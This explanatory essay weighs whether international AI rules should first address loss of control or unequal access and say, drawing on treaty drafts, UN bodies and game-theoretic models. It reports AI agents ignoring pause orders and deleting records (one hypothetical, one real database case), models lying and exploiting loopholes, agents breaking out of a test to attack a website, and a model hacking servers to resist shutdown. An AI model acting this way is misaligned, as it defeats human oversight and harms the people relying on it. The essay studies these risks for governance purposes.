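# Rogue AI or unequal power: which AI risks should international rules address first?

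## The concerns and the forms that international AI rules take

International rules on artificial intelligence are the declarations, standards, treaties and institutions through which governments try to influence how companies and other states build and use AI. In *Architecture Without an Architect?*, the legal scholar Simon Chesterman (2026) notes the usual argument for them, which is that AI crosses borders and companies can choose a country with permissive rules. Governments disagree about which risks these rules should address first. Some prioritize the danger that AI systems act against human interests and escape control. Others worry more that a few states and companies own the technology, take its gains and set the terms on which everyone else uses it.

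In a hypothetical case, a bank in a small island state rents an AI agent from a foreign company to match payments overnight. The agent is a program that plans and carries out tasks with little human supervision. When auditors arrive one Friday, the bank's staff order the agent to change nothing until the auditors leave. It keeps working and deletes a block of old records that it has wrongly identified as duplicates. The staff shut it off on Saturday, but wages and pensions do not arrive for nine days. The bank asks for compensation, but its contract caps the company's liability at one month's fees and sends every dispute to a court in the company's home country. The central bank would like to investigate, but it employs nobody who can examine the model.

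Much of this has real-world parallels. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), by the World Internet Conference, an international body based in Beijing, describes how an AI agent on an online coding platform deleted a company's live database in July 2025, even though the user had asked it to pause changes. It also cites a finding by the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the world's financial system, that generative AI depends on a few suppliers of chips, cloud services and models, with limited alternatives. If many banks rely on the same suppliers, one outage could disrupt them all at once.

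A safety engineer would call the island's case a control failure, because staff gave a clear order, the system did not follow it, and nobody noticed in time. The engineer wants harder tests before release, narrower permissions and an off switch that works at night. The island's finance minister is concerned that the company collected the fees while pensioners bore the loss. The minister wants a liability rule or a compensation fund, and would want the same if a flood in the company's data centre had wiped the records. The foreign minister asks who decided that the agent was fit for a bank. The company did, using its own criteria and industry standards drawn up by a committee that included no one from the island. Neither compensation nor a better off switch would change who makes that decision.

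All three describe the same nine days correctly, but they differ in framing, or what they treat as the problem. That choice affects who counts as relevant to solving it. The engineer's framing requires a testing laboratory, the finance minister's requires lawyers and insurers, and the foreign minister's requires a seat on the committee.

### Three sources of harm

Loss of control, popularly called rogue AI, means that an AI system pursues ends its developers and users did not intend, and that people cannot reliably correct or stop it. The island's staff did stop their agent, a day late, so the case is much less serious than what most people who use the term fear. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 independent experts, reserves the term for scenarios in which regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. It names three conditions for them: a system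 able to undermine human control, a tendency to use that ability, and a setting that offers the opportunity. The setting depends on how critical the surrounding systems are, what the AI can access and what its operators authorise it to do. A clumsy error did so much damage in the island's case because it affected a bank's ledger, a critical system where access and authorisation need particular care.

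People could also lose control of AI slowly. The same review separates active loss of control, where systems work against oversight, from a passive kind, where people rely on AI so heavily that their own control erodes. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise includes cases where AI systems gradually gain economic, cultural and governmental influence.

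Misuse means that people use an AI system to do harm, for example to attack computers or make weapons, and the system follows their instructions. If a thief had stolen a clerk's password and told the agent to delete the records, the island would have gone through the same nine days even though the agent was working correctly.

Other harms follow from who has AI and who does not, and can occur even when AI systems obey their users and those users have no malicious intent. People who worry about them have at least three different concerns.

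The distributional concern is that access to AI, along with its benefits and harms, is shared unequally both between and within countries. Much of the discussion is about the Global South (the developing countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America, the Caribbean and the Pacific), whose countries have differing interests in AI. The usual remedy is capacity building, which means helping countries acquire the skills, computing power, data and institutions they need to use and oversee AI.

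Rule-setting power is the ability to decide the standards, tests and laws that others must follow. A country can have plenty of AI without having this power. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) says that countries that depend on foreign models, cloud services and data may gain access to AI while losing practical control over standards and safeguards. Private firms also hold some of this power, since they make many of the decisions about safeguards and release.

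Concentration of power means that a few states, companies or people gain unchecked control over AI. This is a risk even if the AI obeys them. Suppose the island's supplier threatens to withdraw its agents, which work perfectly, unless the government drops a planned tax. Supplying the agents for free would not solve this problem, because the supplier could still make the threat.

AI harms can be sorted roughly into three kinds. If AI systems did exactly what their users wanted, the harm done by the systems themselves would disappear. If every user also meant well, so would the harm done by people using them. The remaining harm follows from who has the technology. These kinds can overlap, as when a government turns AI on its opponents and so both misuses it and concentrates power.

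Official lists of AI risks group them differently. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* has three categories (malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks), and the World Internet Conference has five, based on type of impact. Both include inequality, mostly as an effect on jobs and incomes. Neither has a separate category for the power to set rules, perhaps because both lists cover what AI might do to people.

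### Why misuse travels with loss of control

Talks on AI safety usually address misuse and loss of control together, although only misuse involves a person who intends harm. Part of the reason is that the same technical capabilities can create both risks. A model that can break into a server can do it for a criminal, or to keep itself running after its operators try to shut it down. A single test of hacking skill therefore helps in assessing both risks, and in both cases the developer has the duty to run it before release.

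The two also overlap. *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that someone might instruct a system to escape human control, out of malice or from a belief that people should have less control over AI. The World Internet Conference puts loss of control and the spread of dangerous capabilities under a single heading, catastrophic and existential risks. In a United Nations press release (2026), Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel, said science cannot guarantee that AI will not cause catastrophic harm, "either on its own or due to malicious users".

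Diplomacy has the same effect. At the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023, delegates discussed misuse, unexpected capabilities, rogue AI and the spread of AI through society. In *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, published by CSIS, a Washington research institute, Michael Frank observed that every country present had already joined the treaty against biological weapons, so they should agree fairly easily to keep AI out of that field. Terrorists also have no delegates at such talks to object. The most contentious topic was AI's spread through society, including lost jobs and concentrated wealth. Critics argued that a focus on the safety of the newest models pushed aside harms that people already suffer. In a speech during the summit, Kamala Harris, then US vice president, asked whether it is not existential for an old man to lose his health cover because of a faulty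 algorithm.

Discussing misuse and loss of control together as "safety risks" can make the case for loss of control look stronger than it is. Criminals' use of AI is already well documented, while experts disagree far more about loss of control. Evidence of misuse does not support claims about loss of control, even when the same test measures both.

### What a rule can look like

A declaration states shared aims but creates no legal duty. A government that ignores a declaration it signed may still damage its reputation. UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on the ethics of AI is similarly non-binding, although states formally adopted it. Chesterman calls the international response to AI "overwhelmingly non-binding" but does not treat this as a failure in itself, because human rights norms also began with commitments that many states joined but that imposed only weak obligations.

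A voluntary commitment is a promise by a company or state to act in a particular way. In 2025, twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks for their frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Some of these frameworks are based on capability thresholds. A capability threshold is a measured level of AI ability at which extra duties begin, or at which states would have to consult one another. The United Nations panel notes that developers currently define their own thresholds, without standard tests or outside verification.

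A technical standard specifies how to build, test or document a system. Engineers from companies and national standards bodies write most standards, in meetings that few outsiders follow. Nobody has to obey a standard until a law, a public buyer or an insurer requires it. After that, a supplier who ignores it loses business, which gives the people who write standards a good deal of power to set rules.

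A treaty binds the states that ratify it. The main example so far is the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, of September 2024. Treaties reach companies only indirectly, through the laws of states that have joined, which is a weakness because private firms make so many of the decisions about AI. Most binding law on AI is national or regional, and the most important example is the European Union's AI Act.

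An institution is a standing body with staff and a mandate. Proposals for "an international agency for AI" can follow very different models: the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites; the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which reviews research; and CERN, the European physics laboratory, where states pool money for science.

Each form would have done something different for the island. A declaration would have given its foreign minister a statement to quote. A standard on agents' permissions might have prevented the deletion, a treaty could have given the island access to a court closer to home, and an institution could have lent the central bank an investigator.

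Either a club or a universal forum can make any of these rules. A club, such as the G7, the G20 or the OECD, admits only selected members, while a universal forum, such as the United Nations, is open to all states. Demanding terms are easier to agree on in a club, among governments that already think alike. A universal forum gives a small island state a vote, and therefore some reason to regard the resulting rule as its own.

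Two UN bodies on AI originated in the Global Digital Compact, which member states adopted in September 2024 as part of the United Nations' *Pact for the Future, Global Digital Compact and Declaration on Future Generations*. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts, serving in a personal capacity, who assess the evidence on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts each year but do not prescribe policy. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is an annual meeting of governments, companies, researchers and civil groups. Its co-chairs produce a summary, but it makes no binding rules. Its first session took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The UN General Assembly adopted without a vote the *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), which set up both bodies and excluded military AI from their remit.

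### Why governments have to choose

Limited time and money make it hard for governments to pursue every concern at once, as the UN's own arrangements show. The General Assembly gave the Dialogue up to two days a year to cover seven groups of themes, including safe systems, capacity gaps, human rights and open-source software. It asked the Secretary-General to provide staff "within existing resources and mandates" and left travel support for delegates from developing countries to voluntary donors.

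Expertise is also scarce. According to the United Nations panel, most countries, including many rich ones, lack the technical knowledge to assess frontier models. A ministry with two people who can read a safety evaluation has to decide which negotiation to assign them to. Governments also have limited political capital, meaning the favours and pressure they can use to get others to agree. Chesterman writes that when states discussed global structures for AI at the UN's Summit of the Future in 2024, there was "no appetite and even less money" for anything ambitious.

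The co-chairs of the second Dialogue, which meets in New York in 2027, must consult governments to agree on priority areas for international AI governance. The outcome will feed into a review of the Compact during the Assembly session that opens in September 2027. That review may also determine whether the Panel and the Dialogue continue.

Some of the disagreement over which AI risks to address first arises because people don't specify whether "first" means first on the agenda, first in line for money, or first to get binding obligations. The World Internet Conference sorts its responses by urgency and by how hard the damage is to undo. It calls for quick containment of frequent, fast-spreading harms, long-term monitoring of slow ones, and tests and thresholds before deployment for severe, irreversible ones. Under this approach, a government could spend most of its money on access and still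 want the strictest rules for loss of control.

### Where the positions part

Some of the disagreement is about evidence. Gaps between countries in computing power and skills can be measured now, although their long-run effects are harder to establish. The worst forms of loss of control have not happened and may never happen, but proof of them may come too late to act on. Even people who agree on the facts can differ on how much proof a rule should require.

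They also disagree about whether the remedies conflict. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, so anyone with suitable hardware can run and alter it. Such a model would let the island's bank keep its data at home and would free it from a supplier's threats. But nobody can recall the model after release, and users can remove its safeguards. If safety requires tight limits on who may hold powerful models, those limits may deny poorer countries the independence they want. How often the two aims conflict is an open question.

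The choice of concern also affects how many states need to take part. Only a few states host companies that build frontier AI, so a rule on how to train it might need only their signatures. A rule on sharing the gains from AI needs both the states that have them and the states that lack them, and a small group can hardly claim to decide for everyone who writes the rules. How governments first frame the problem may therefore determine which states are invited, and those that attend then shape how it is framed next.

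A more fundamental doubt is whether attention to one concern takes any away from the others, since the same inspectors, tests and incident reports might serve several. Another is whether new global rules would help at all, given how little the existing ones bind anyone.

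## The case for putting loss of control first

People who would start international rules with loss of control argue that AI systems are gaining ability faster than anyone is learning to direct them. They also argue that a serious failure could be permanent and would spread beyond the country where it began, and that competition keeps any one company or state from slowing down alone. They conclude that national law can do less about this danger than about most others, so international rules should address it first. The conclusion depends on each of these steps, and critics dispute different ones.

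### Why this danger might be different

Developers train an AI model with an automated process that adjusts hundreds of billions of numbers, called weights, until the model performs well. They cannot simply write a goal into those numbers. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) build their case on this fact in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US nonprofit concerned with superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. They point out that current models still lie to users and exploit loopholes in their tasks, despite developers' best efforts. They expect alignment, the work of getting AI to pursue what people intend, to be far harder in systems smarter than the people who build them.

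Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, a leading AI developer, also wants progress to slow. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he writes that a pause made little sense when people proposed one in 2023, because models were then so weak that studying their alignment was like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He gives two reasons for taking a different view now. First, AI has been speeding up its own development since about the summer of 2026, and this recursive self-improvement could outrun people's ability to understand the results. Second, OpenAI disclosed in July that its agents had broken out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share code. Amodei believes that spending an extra year or two on alignment could greatly reduce the danger.

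Most safety rules follow accidents. When an aircraft crashes, investigators find out why, and regulators ground similar aircraft until someone fixes the fault. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could learn about superintelligence this way, because an AI system that permanently disempowered people would leave nobody able to correct the mistake. They accept that AI might also bring mass unemployment, new weapons and police states, but they think humanity would probably survive those.

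Banning dangerous AI development at home would give a state little protection, because a system that escaped its developers in another country could act across borders. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries paused and nothing restrained anyone else, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years.

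Researchers have used game theory to work out when fear of disaster would make rivals stop. In a nuclear standoff, a state that holds its fire can expect to survive because its rival fears retaliation. The more destructive a war would be, the more a state would have to gain from a first strike before launching one. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race to human-level AI in which this deterrence fails. Suppose there is a one-in-five chance that the leader's system escapes control and ruins everyone. A state faces that chance whether it leads or stays behind, so the expected harm cancels out when it compares the two options, and even a far worse disaster would give it no reason to wait.

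*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) is more hopeful. Its two players choose between racing and a moratorium. Racing makes them less safe, and the harm from losing control can exceed the benefit of winning. As Aditya Sinha explains in The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, the model has four outcomes: both sides pause; both race; both want to pause but distrust each other; or the leader pauses while the laggard races to overtake it, until the laggard comes to see the harm from a catastrophe as too great. Fear of losing control can lead to restraint in this model because a joint pause, which a treaty is meant to make possible, makes both players safer. In the harsher model, a state that waits changes nothing.

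States racing to build AGI may also gain less than they expect. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that a state gains a decisive advantage only if it stays in control of its own best systems. The rapid self-improvement that could produce such an advantage also makes it more likely that no human controls those systems.

### A test for ranking dangers

The argument implies that risks can be compared by multiplying each harm's probability by its severity, and then by the share of the harm that only international rules can prevent. That share excludes harm that national laws would prevent anyway and harm that no rule could prevent.

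The numbers below are invented. They cover the next ten years and use a severity scale on which a deep global recession scores 20.

| Case | Probability | Severity | Share only international rules can remove | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal access to AI | 90% | 20 | 25% | 4.5 |
| Loss of control | 2% | 1,000 | 40% | 8 |
| Loss of control, lower probability | 1% | 1,000 | 40% | 4 |
| Loss of control, lower share | 2% | 1,000 | 20% | 4 |

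Loss of control ranks first if its probability is 2% and second if it is 1%, and no forecaster can tell the two apart. It also drops to second if international rules could remove only half as much of the risk as assumed. That could happen because a few states host most frontier developers and their own laws would remove much of the risk, or because the states that matter would ignore a treaty. Someone can therefore believe that loss of control is by far the worst danger and still not put it first for international rules.

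The test leaves out a rule's downsides. This matters most for a halt on AI development, which would delay new medicines as well as the danger.

### The calls to slow down

For years the companies building frontier AI warned about its dangers and kept accelerating its development. In July 2026 more than 1,000 of their employees asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to "deliberately pace" automated AI development (Gold, 2026, *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*). Amodei signed the request. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, did not, but he said in an interview published the same day that the industry might have to slow down. That month Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a standards body that would test frontier models before release and could eventually coordinate a slowdown (Business Standard, *From AI race to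 AI brakes*).

In early September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, left the industry and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" (AFP, *Anthropic Boss Calls For AI Slowdown, Altman And Musk Agree*, 2026). In his essay of 12 September, Amodei asks every frontier company to give outside evaluators the access an employee would have, and says Anthropic will do so whatever the others decide. He also calls for companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and for their governments to seek an agreement with authoritarian states, including China.

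Within nine hours, the leaders of the four biggest AI labs had endorsed a slower pace, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Altman promised to admit evaluators on the same terms. Elon Musk, who owns xAI, wrote "Dario is right", and Hassabis approved of the direction but said the details needed work. None of these endorsements specified how much slower, as Sinha complains in The New Indian Express. *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call*, in The Business Times, also raised a legal problem, since competition authorities might not let rivals agree on their pace.

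In the September essay, pacing means that companies take enough time to make their models safe and that outsiders confirm it. Amodei never proposed a halt, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, he calls one "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build the technology first.

The first joint result was a modest one-page White House accord on "super intelligence", which six technology executives, including Amodei and Musk, signed on 29 September. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* describes its four terms: internal controls, a team to check them, an outside evaluator and a committee of the company's board. None of these terms limits speed, and nobody can enforce the accord in court.

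### The Security Council session

France convened the UN Security Council on 23 September 2026 to discuss AI and international security. The Council had discussed AI in 2023 and 2024. This time the heads of two companies that build frontier models told it that the technology might escape human control.

Amodei asked for agreements against using AI to develop biological weapons, common standards for testing models, stronger systems of evaluation and verification, and an international channel for reporting serious incidents (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026). The tests would cover loss of control and misuse. He also promised that Anthropic would "slow down as much as necessary" to make each new system safe, according to Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control*.

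OpenAI's chief, Sam Altman, made fewer proposals that diplomats could write into a treaty. He said that laboratories in San Francisco should not make the most important decisions alone, and that governments accountable to the public should shape them. Open Magazine's *Sam Altman, Dario Amodei Urge AI Safeguards at UN* (2026) also reports that he urged developers not to build systems they cannot adequately align, monitor and make safe. He said that competition was no excuse for rash decisions, and that OpenAI had slowed down on its own in the past and would do so again.

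In *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*, Bengio called for much stricter rules, including licences for frontier AI like those for medicine, aviation and nuclear energy. Developers would have to show independent experts that a system is safe to train, and again that it is safe to release. They would also carry liability insurance and report every security incident under a common definition. Bengio named concentration of power as a global threat alongside misuse and loss of control, so the speech only partly fits the case for putting loss of control first.

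Bengio also denied that the companies are stuck in a race. He said in the speech that the race is "not a law of nature" because the companies chose it. The companies have told the public they would slow down if they could, and Bengio replied that they can.

This seems to contradict the claim that competition stops anyone from slowing alone, and Altman's remark about OpenAI supports Bengio. A company that has slowed before can do it again, but it cannot make its rivals slow too, and if they carry on, most of the danger remains. Bengio accepted something close to this and told the Council not to count on the companies' restraint. The claim about competition still holds in a weaker form. Companies are responsible for choosing to race, but a slowdown will probably last only if a rule also binds their competitors.

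In reply, Britain's foreign secretary said that protecting the public could not be left to technology companies, France wanted an international framework, and China called for stronger regulation and cross-border cooperation. The United States rejected a global regulatory scheme.

### The rules this view leads to

Mandatory testing usually comes first. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes a proposal, aimed mainly at the US government, that Anthropic published in June 2026. Outside testers would examine the most capable models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. A government agency could block or withdraw a model. Developers would publish a risk report at least every six months and tell the agency about serious security incidents within 15 days.

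A rule like this needs a threshold so that it does not cover small projects. Anthropic would start by applying the duties to developers that train a model with more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP, the basic arithmetic steps of training) and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. The company wants to move to capability thresholds later, because dangerous models will probably need less computing power as methods improve.

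Governments have made the most progress together on reporting AI incidents. Amodei credits the White House with setting up a hotline to China for this purpose. The hotline requires little trust because either side can use it without giving the other access to its data centres.

Limits on the speed of AI development require far more verification. Sinha, in The New Indian Express, describes four levels of agreement that Amodei envisages with China, rising from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause. The level just below the pause is a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement, which Amodei models on the Cold War talks that capped nuclear missiles. Sinha objects that satellites could count missiles, but a data centre looks the same from outside whether it is training an AI model's successor or answering users' questions. Similarly, the 1963 test ban treaty left out underground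 explosions because nobody could detect them from a distance.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) models why detecting cheating matters. Suppose continued cooperation is worth 1, winning the race 2, and a catastrophe 0. Suppose also that an uncontrolled race has a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe and, for simplicity, that losing is worth 0. If the other side detects cheating quickly, the cheating state has about an even chance of winning, so cheating is worth 0.5 × 0.9 × 2 = 0.9, which is less than cooperation. If slow detection lets it build up a secret lead and win 80% of the time, cheating is worth 1.44, which is more than cooperation, even though the payoffs and the chance of catastrophe are the same.

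### A draft treaty on superintelligence

Some who hold this view think testing and pacing are too weak. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, a 2023 draft, would have imposed a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development, based on principles from the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. The MIRI draft of November 2025 has the same aim and spells out how states would check on one another.

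The United States and China would lead the agreement as the first members of its Executive Council. A technical body would coordinate the restrictions and checks. Scher and colleagues want as many states as possible to join, but they keep the Council small so that it can change the rules quickly. Two governments could therefore change the rules that most members have to follow.

The agreement's central rule would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. People could keep using existing models. The ceiling is low, since DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train. MIRI's agreement would make such a run illegal, whereas a developer could carry it out under Anthropic's proposal without triggering any of the new duties.

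To enforce the limit, states would find existing AI chips, track new ones from the factory and inspect how owners use them. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s outside a monitored site. H100s are powerful Nvidia chips, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. Inspectors would need continuous physical access until engineers develop tamper-resistant monitoring built into the chips.

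Limits on chips would not be enough, because better methods get more out of the same hardware. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a level of ability that takes 10^24 FLOP to reach today would take 10^22 in a little over four years, and a developer could then build a forbidden model without anyone's approval. The draft therefore restricts research too, including work that would help people evade inspection. Inspectors would interview researchers and rely on whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills.

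Countries that refused to join would face export controls on chips and chip-making equipment. A state that went ahead with developing superintelligence could expect sanctions, and then members would use whatever other means they had to disrupt the work. The restrictions might last for decades. Conditions for lifting them could include several years of proven success in alignment research and strong controls on misuse.

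Scher and colleagues admit that their proposal has major drawbacks. The world would lose some of AI's benefits, the United States would give up its lead, inspections might expose secrets, and governments could abuse the power to track chips and researchers. They argue that the risk of abuse is worse on the present course, which might leave perhaps one to ten people in control of the most powerful technology ever built. They also concede that the political will does not yet exist, and propose starting with transparency and confidence-building measures.

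Part of the draft's design may already be out of date. The draft aims to halt progress before AI can automate AI research, and it mainly controls training. Its authors warn that once a model can do much of that research, governments would also have to control how people use it, which means more intrusive inspection. According to Amodei, AI began to speed up its own development in the summer of 2026.

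### The objection that the danger is speculative

No AI system has irreversibly escaped human control, so nobody can calculate how often it happens, and the available figures are opinions. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of people at leading AI conferences, in which 38% saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. Most respondents gave lower odds. Amodei has put the chance that things go very badly at 25%.

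A large enough disaster can also outweigh a very low probability. If the severity in the earlier table were 10 million instead of 1,000, a probability of one in 100,000 would still give loss of control a score of 40. Sinha, in The New Indian Express, compares this to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a slight chance of an infinite reward should decide what one believes. Any pause can be justified if the estimated harm is high enough, and the people who want the pause are the ones who estimate the harm.

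The incidents of 2026 weaken the objection, because real systems attacked real targets that nobody had assigned. Bengio told the Council that many independent experts had validated the reports. The incidents do not show that such systems could resist a determined effort to shut them down, and Amodei concedes that the Hugging Face attack hurt nobody and did minimal economic damage. Amodei fears that within six to twelve months a similar swarm could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. The forecast period ends in September 2027, so critics will soon have some evidence about Amodei's judgement.

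The doubt matters more for stricter rules. Requiring incident reports and tests makes sense even if a global disaster is improbable, because the burden is small compared with the harm. Justifying a decades-long ban on training takes a much firmer belief that the danger is large.

### The objection that company heads gain

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei is sincere but argues that the proposals all benefit Anthropic, since they would require its competitors to adopt tests it already runs. Sinha adds that if every model needs a certificate, the companies that lead when the rule starts will tend to stay ahead.

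Karpf is especially doubtful about embedded evaluators. Bank examiners can do their job because the government sends them and can impose fines. Evaluators who depend on a company's invitation would work beside its staff, probably for far less money, and many would later apply for jobs there. Karpf compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before Enron collapsed. Altman, the OpenAI chief, anticipated some of this in July. He said a slowdown must not feel like collusion or like regulatory capture, in which an industry controls its own regulator, according to The Straits Times' *AI industry slowdown may be needed after security scare, leaders warn*.

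A warning can be true even if the person who gives it profits from it. MIRI has no frontier model to sell, and its treaty would outlaw the training on which Anthropic and OpenAI depend. Amodei, however, supports the rules that let Anthropic keep building and rejects the one that would make it stop. This is a much stronger reason to keep company heads from designing the rules than to dismiss the danger. Governments could answer part of Karpf's objection by employing the evaluators themselves, as they do bank examiners, though they would have to compete with a company that advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000.

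## The case for putting unequal access and unequal say first

People who want international rules to address unequal access and unequal say first argue that AI already harms people who had no part in deciding how it is used. They expect early leads in computing power, data and standards to grow, because each lead helps a country keep the others. Most governments could not outbid an AI company for evaluators, and have no frontier company for them to evaluate. States absent from the negotiations have to follow rules made with other countries in mind. Supporters also argue that inequality causes conflict and migration, which affect rich countries too.

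Interest in AI now extends well beyond the countries that build it. At the UN General Assembly's annual debate in September 2026, 128 of the 194 speeches mentioned AI, compared with five in 2022, and equitable access was among the main themes, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Two months later, at an AI safety summit in Barbados, Secretary-General António Guterres said AI was driving "the biggest transfer of power in the history of humankind", according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026).

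### Harms that have already begun

Gruver-Barr and LaForge (2023), who work with the US think tank New America, made an early version of the case in *Minding the AI Power Gap*, two weeks after the Bletchley summit. They were among the critics who thought the summit had neglected more urgent risks, though they accepted that governments need treaties on issues such as autonomous weapons. They pointed out that biased facial recognition and scoring systems were already harming minorities in countries including Brazil, the United States and China, and that people in insecure jobs were labelling data and moderating content for AI systems. They also cited a McKinsey projection that by 2030 rich countries could gain up to five times as much from AI as developing ones.

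These examples call for different remedies. The United States and China have more AI than anyone else, so wider access would not have protected the people whom a biased system misjudged. Those people needed some say over whether the authorities could use it. Data workers need better labour laws. Only the McKinsey projection is about access. If it proves right, poorer countries will gain something from AI but fall further behind.

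### How a lead might grow

*The Differentiated Global South* (Cai and Guan, 2026), a report from Fudan University in Shanghai, explains more fully why the gap might widen by itself. It describes four imbalances that reinforce one another: in infrastructure, in capital and models, in whose regulations spread abroad, and in influence over international bodies.

Suppose a country has few data centres and an unreliable electricity supply. Its engineers can't do much with AI at home, so the best of them leave. Its health ministry then has nobody who can examine foreign diagnostic systems before it buys them, so it has no test results to bring to the meetings where engineers write standards for such systems. The companies that do attend get standards that suit their products, and a local start-up has to pay to meet those standards.

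Unequal gains from data may add to the imbalance. Danish (2026), in *Engaging the UN Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence for the Global South*, argues that large AI companies take data from developing countries, process it abroad and keep most of the value. Danish works at the South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, and asks the UN's scientific panel to work out how much value leaves these countries and how they could keep more of it. The claim is plausible, but Danish gives no estimate, so the scale of the loss is unknown.

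Like the argument about loss of control, this argument for acting early holds that delay could make the damage permanent. It is the weaker of the two, because countries have lost technological leads before, and a poor country can adapt an open-weight model without training its own. Cai and Guan warn that running a model takes chips and skilled staff, even if the model is free to download. Even so, a country that misses the next five years can still catch up later, though at greater expense, while nobody could recover from a permanent loss of control.

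The claim about conflict and migration is the least supported. Gruver-Barr and LaForge write that the widening gap "will almost certainly fuel more populism, migration, and conflict". They point to people fleeing war, poverty and climate change, but give no evidence that AI would increase their number. For that to happen, AI would have to destroy jobs or hold back growth in poorer countries, and enough of the people affected would have to leave or take up arms. Poverty can also keep people at home, because migrating costs money. Advocates still have a good reason to make the claim, because it gives rich countries a selfish motive to help.

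### Access without a say, and a say without access

The United Arab Emirates has money, data centres and near-universal internet access, but it depends on advanced American chips, and the US government decides who may buy them. Barbados, by contrast, buys its AI from abroad but has the same vote in the UN General Assembly as the United States, and it hosted a global summit in November 2026.

That vote gives developing countries less influence than it seems to. As Cai and Guan point out, these countries have the most voice in bodies whose decisions bind nobody, such as the General Assembly. They have the least where rules with practical force are made, including technical bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), where participation takes specialists and money, and the arrangements through which a few governments control exports. In 2025 some 118 countries were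 party to no significant international initiative on AI governance, according to a UN count cited in the World Economic Forum's *The UN has moved to close the gap in AI governance* (2025).

Rules made elsewhere still affect these countries. A government that wants to sell to the European Union, or receive its development money, has a reason to copy the EU's AI Act. Cai and Guan note that this gives a small ministry a clear template, but local companies may have to pay for compliance before they have anything to sell. American influence comes through cloud services, chips and export controls, and Chinese influence through cheap infrastructure and open models. Many countries combine parts of all three approaches, and their regulators have to deal with the contradictions.

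Delay matters more for a country's say in the rules than for its access to computing power. A country that gets computing power in 2030 instead of 2027 has lost three years. But if it joins an institution after the founders have settled the voting rules, definitions and tests, it may never get a chance to reopen them. This is the best reason to address unequal say first, even for people who think loss of control is the greater danger, because someone has to decide who writes the rules on loss of control. It is a stronger argument for inviting countries early than for spending early on data centres.

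### What developing countries and civil groups ask for

The South Centre's *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), presented in Geneva in July, sets out seven priorities. The South Centre wants countries to treat training data as a sovereign resource, so that they control how others use it and share in the proceeds. It asks for finance for infrastructure, partnerships to build skills, and open-source AI that people can adapt to local languages. It says that access without the capability to use AI "does not amount to inclusion". It also wants developing countries to help write standards, safety approaches and evaluation methods.

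The Global South Alliance, which speaks for civil society groups, wants funding for regional testing centres led by institutions and civil groups from developing countries. Its *Priorities for the United Nations Global Dialogue on AI Governance* proposes that these centres examine AI systems before anyone uses them in welfare, health, education or policing. Companies that call a system safe would have to describe their test conditions and publish failure rates by language and gender.

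Such testing matters because an AI system can work well in one language and badly in another. Leading speech-recognition systems had error rates below 6% in English and above 60% in Yoruba, a language with tens of millions of speakers in West Africa, according to figures from the Gates Foundation in Gulf News' *AI investment boom leaves social impact behind* (2026). A hospital in Lagos could buy a dictation tool with an excellent safety record, based on accurate tests in English, and still get notes from Yoruba speech that no doctor should rely on. Meeting this demand would also cost little compared with building data centres, and a company could do it without giving away any technology.

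Mandatory technology transfer is much harder. The South Centre wants it alongside training and technical assistance. Private companies own most of the technology, so their home countries would have to pass laws requiring them to share it. The United States, which rejected global regulation of AI at the Security Council, is unlikely to pass such laws.

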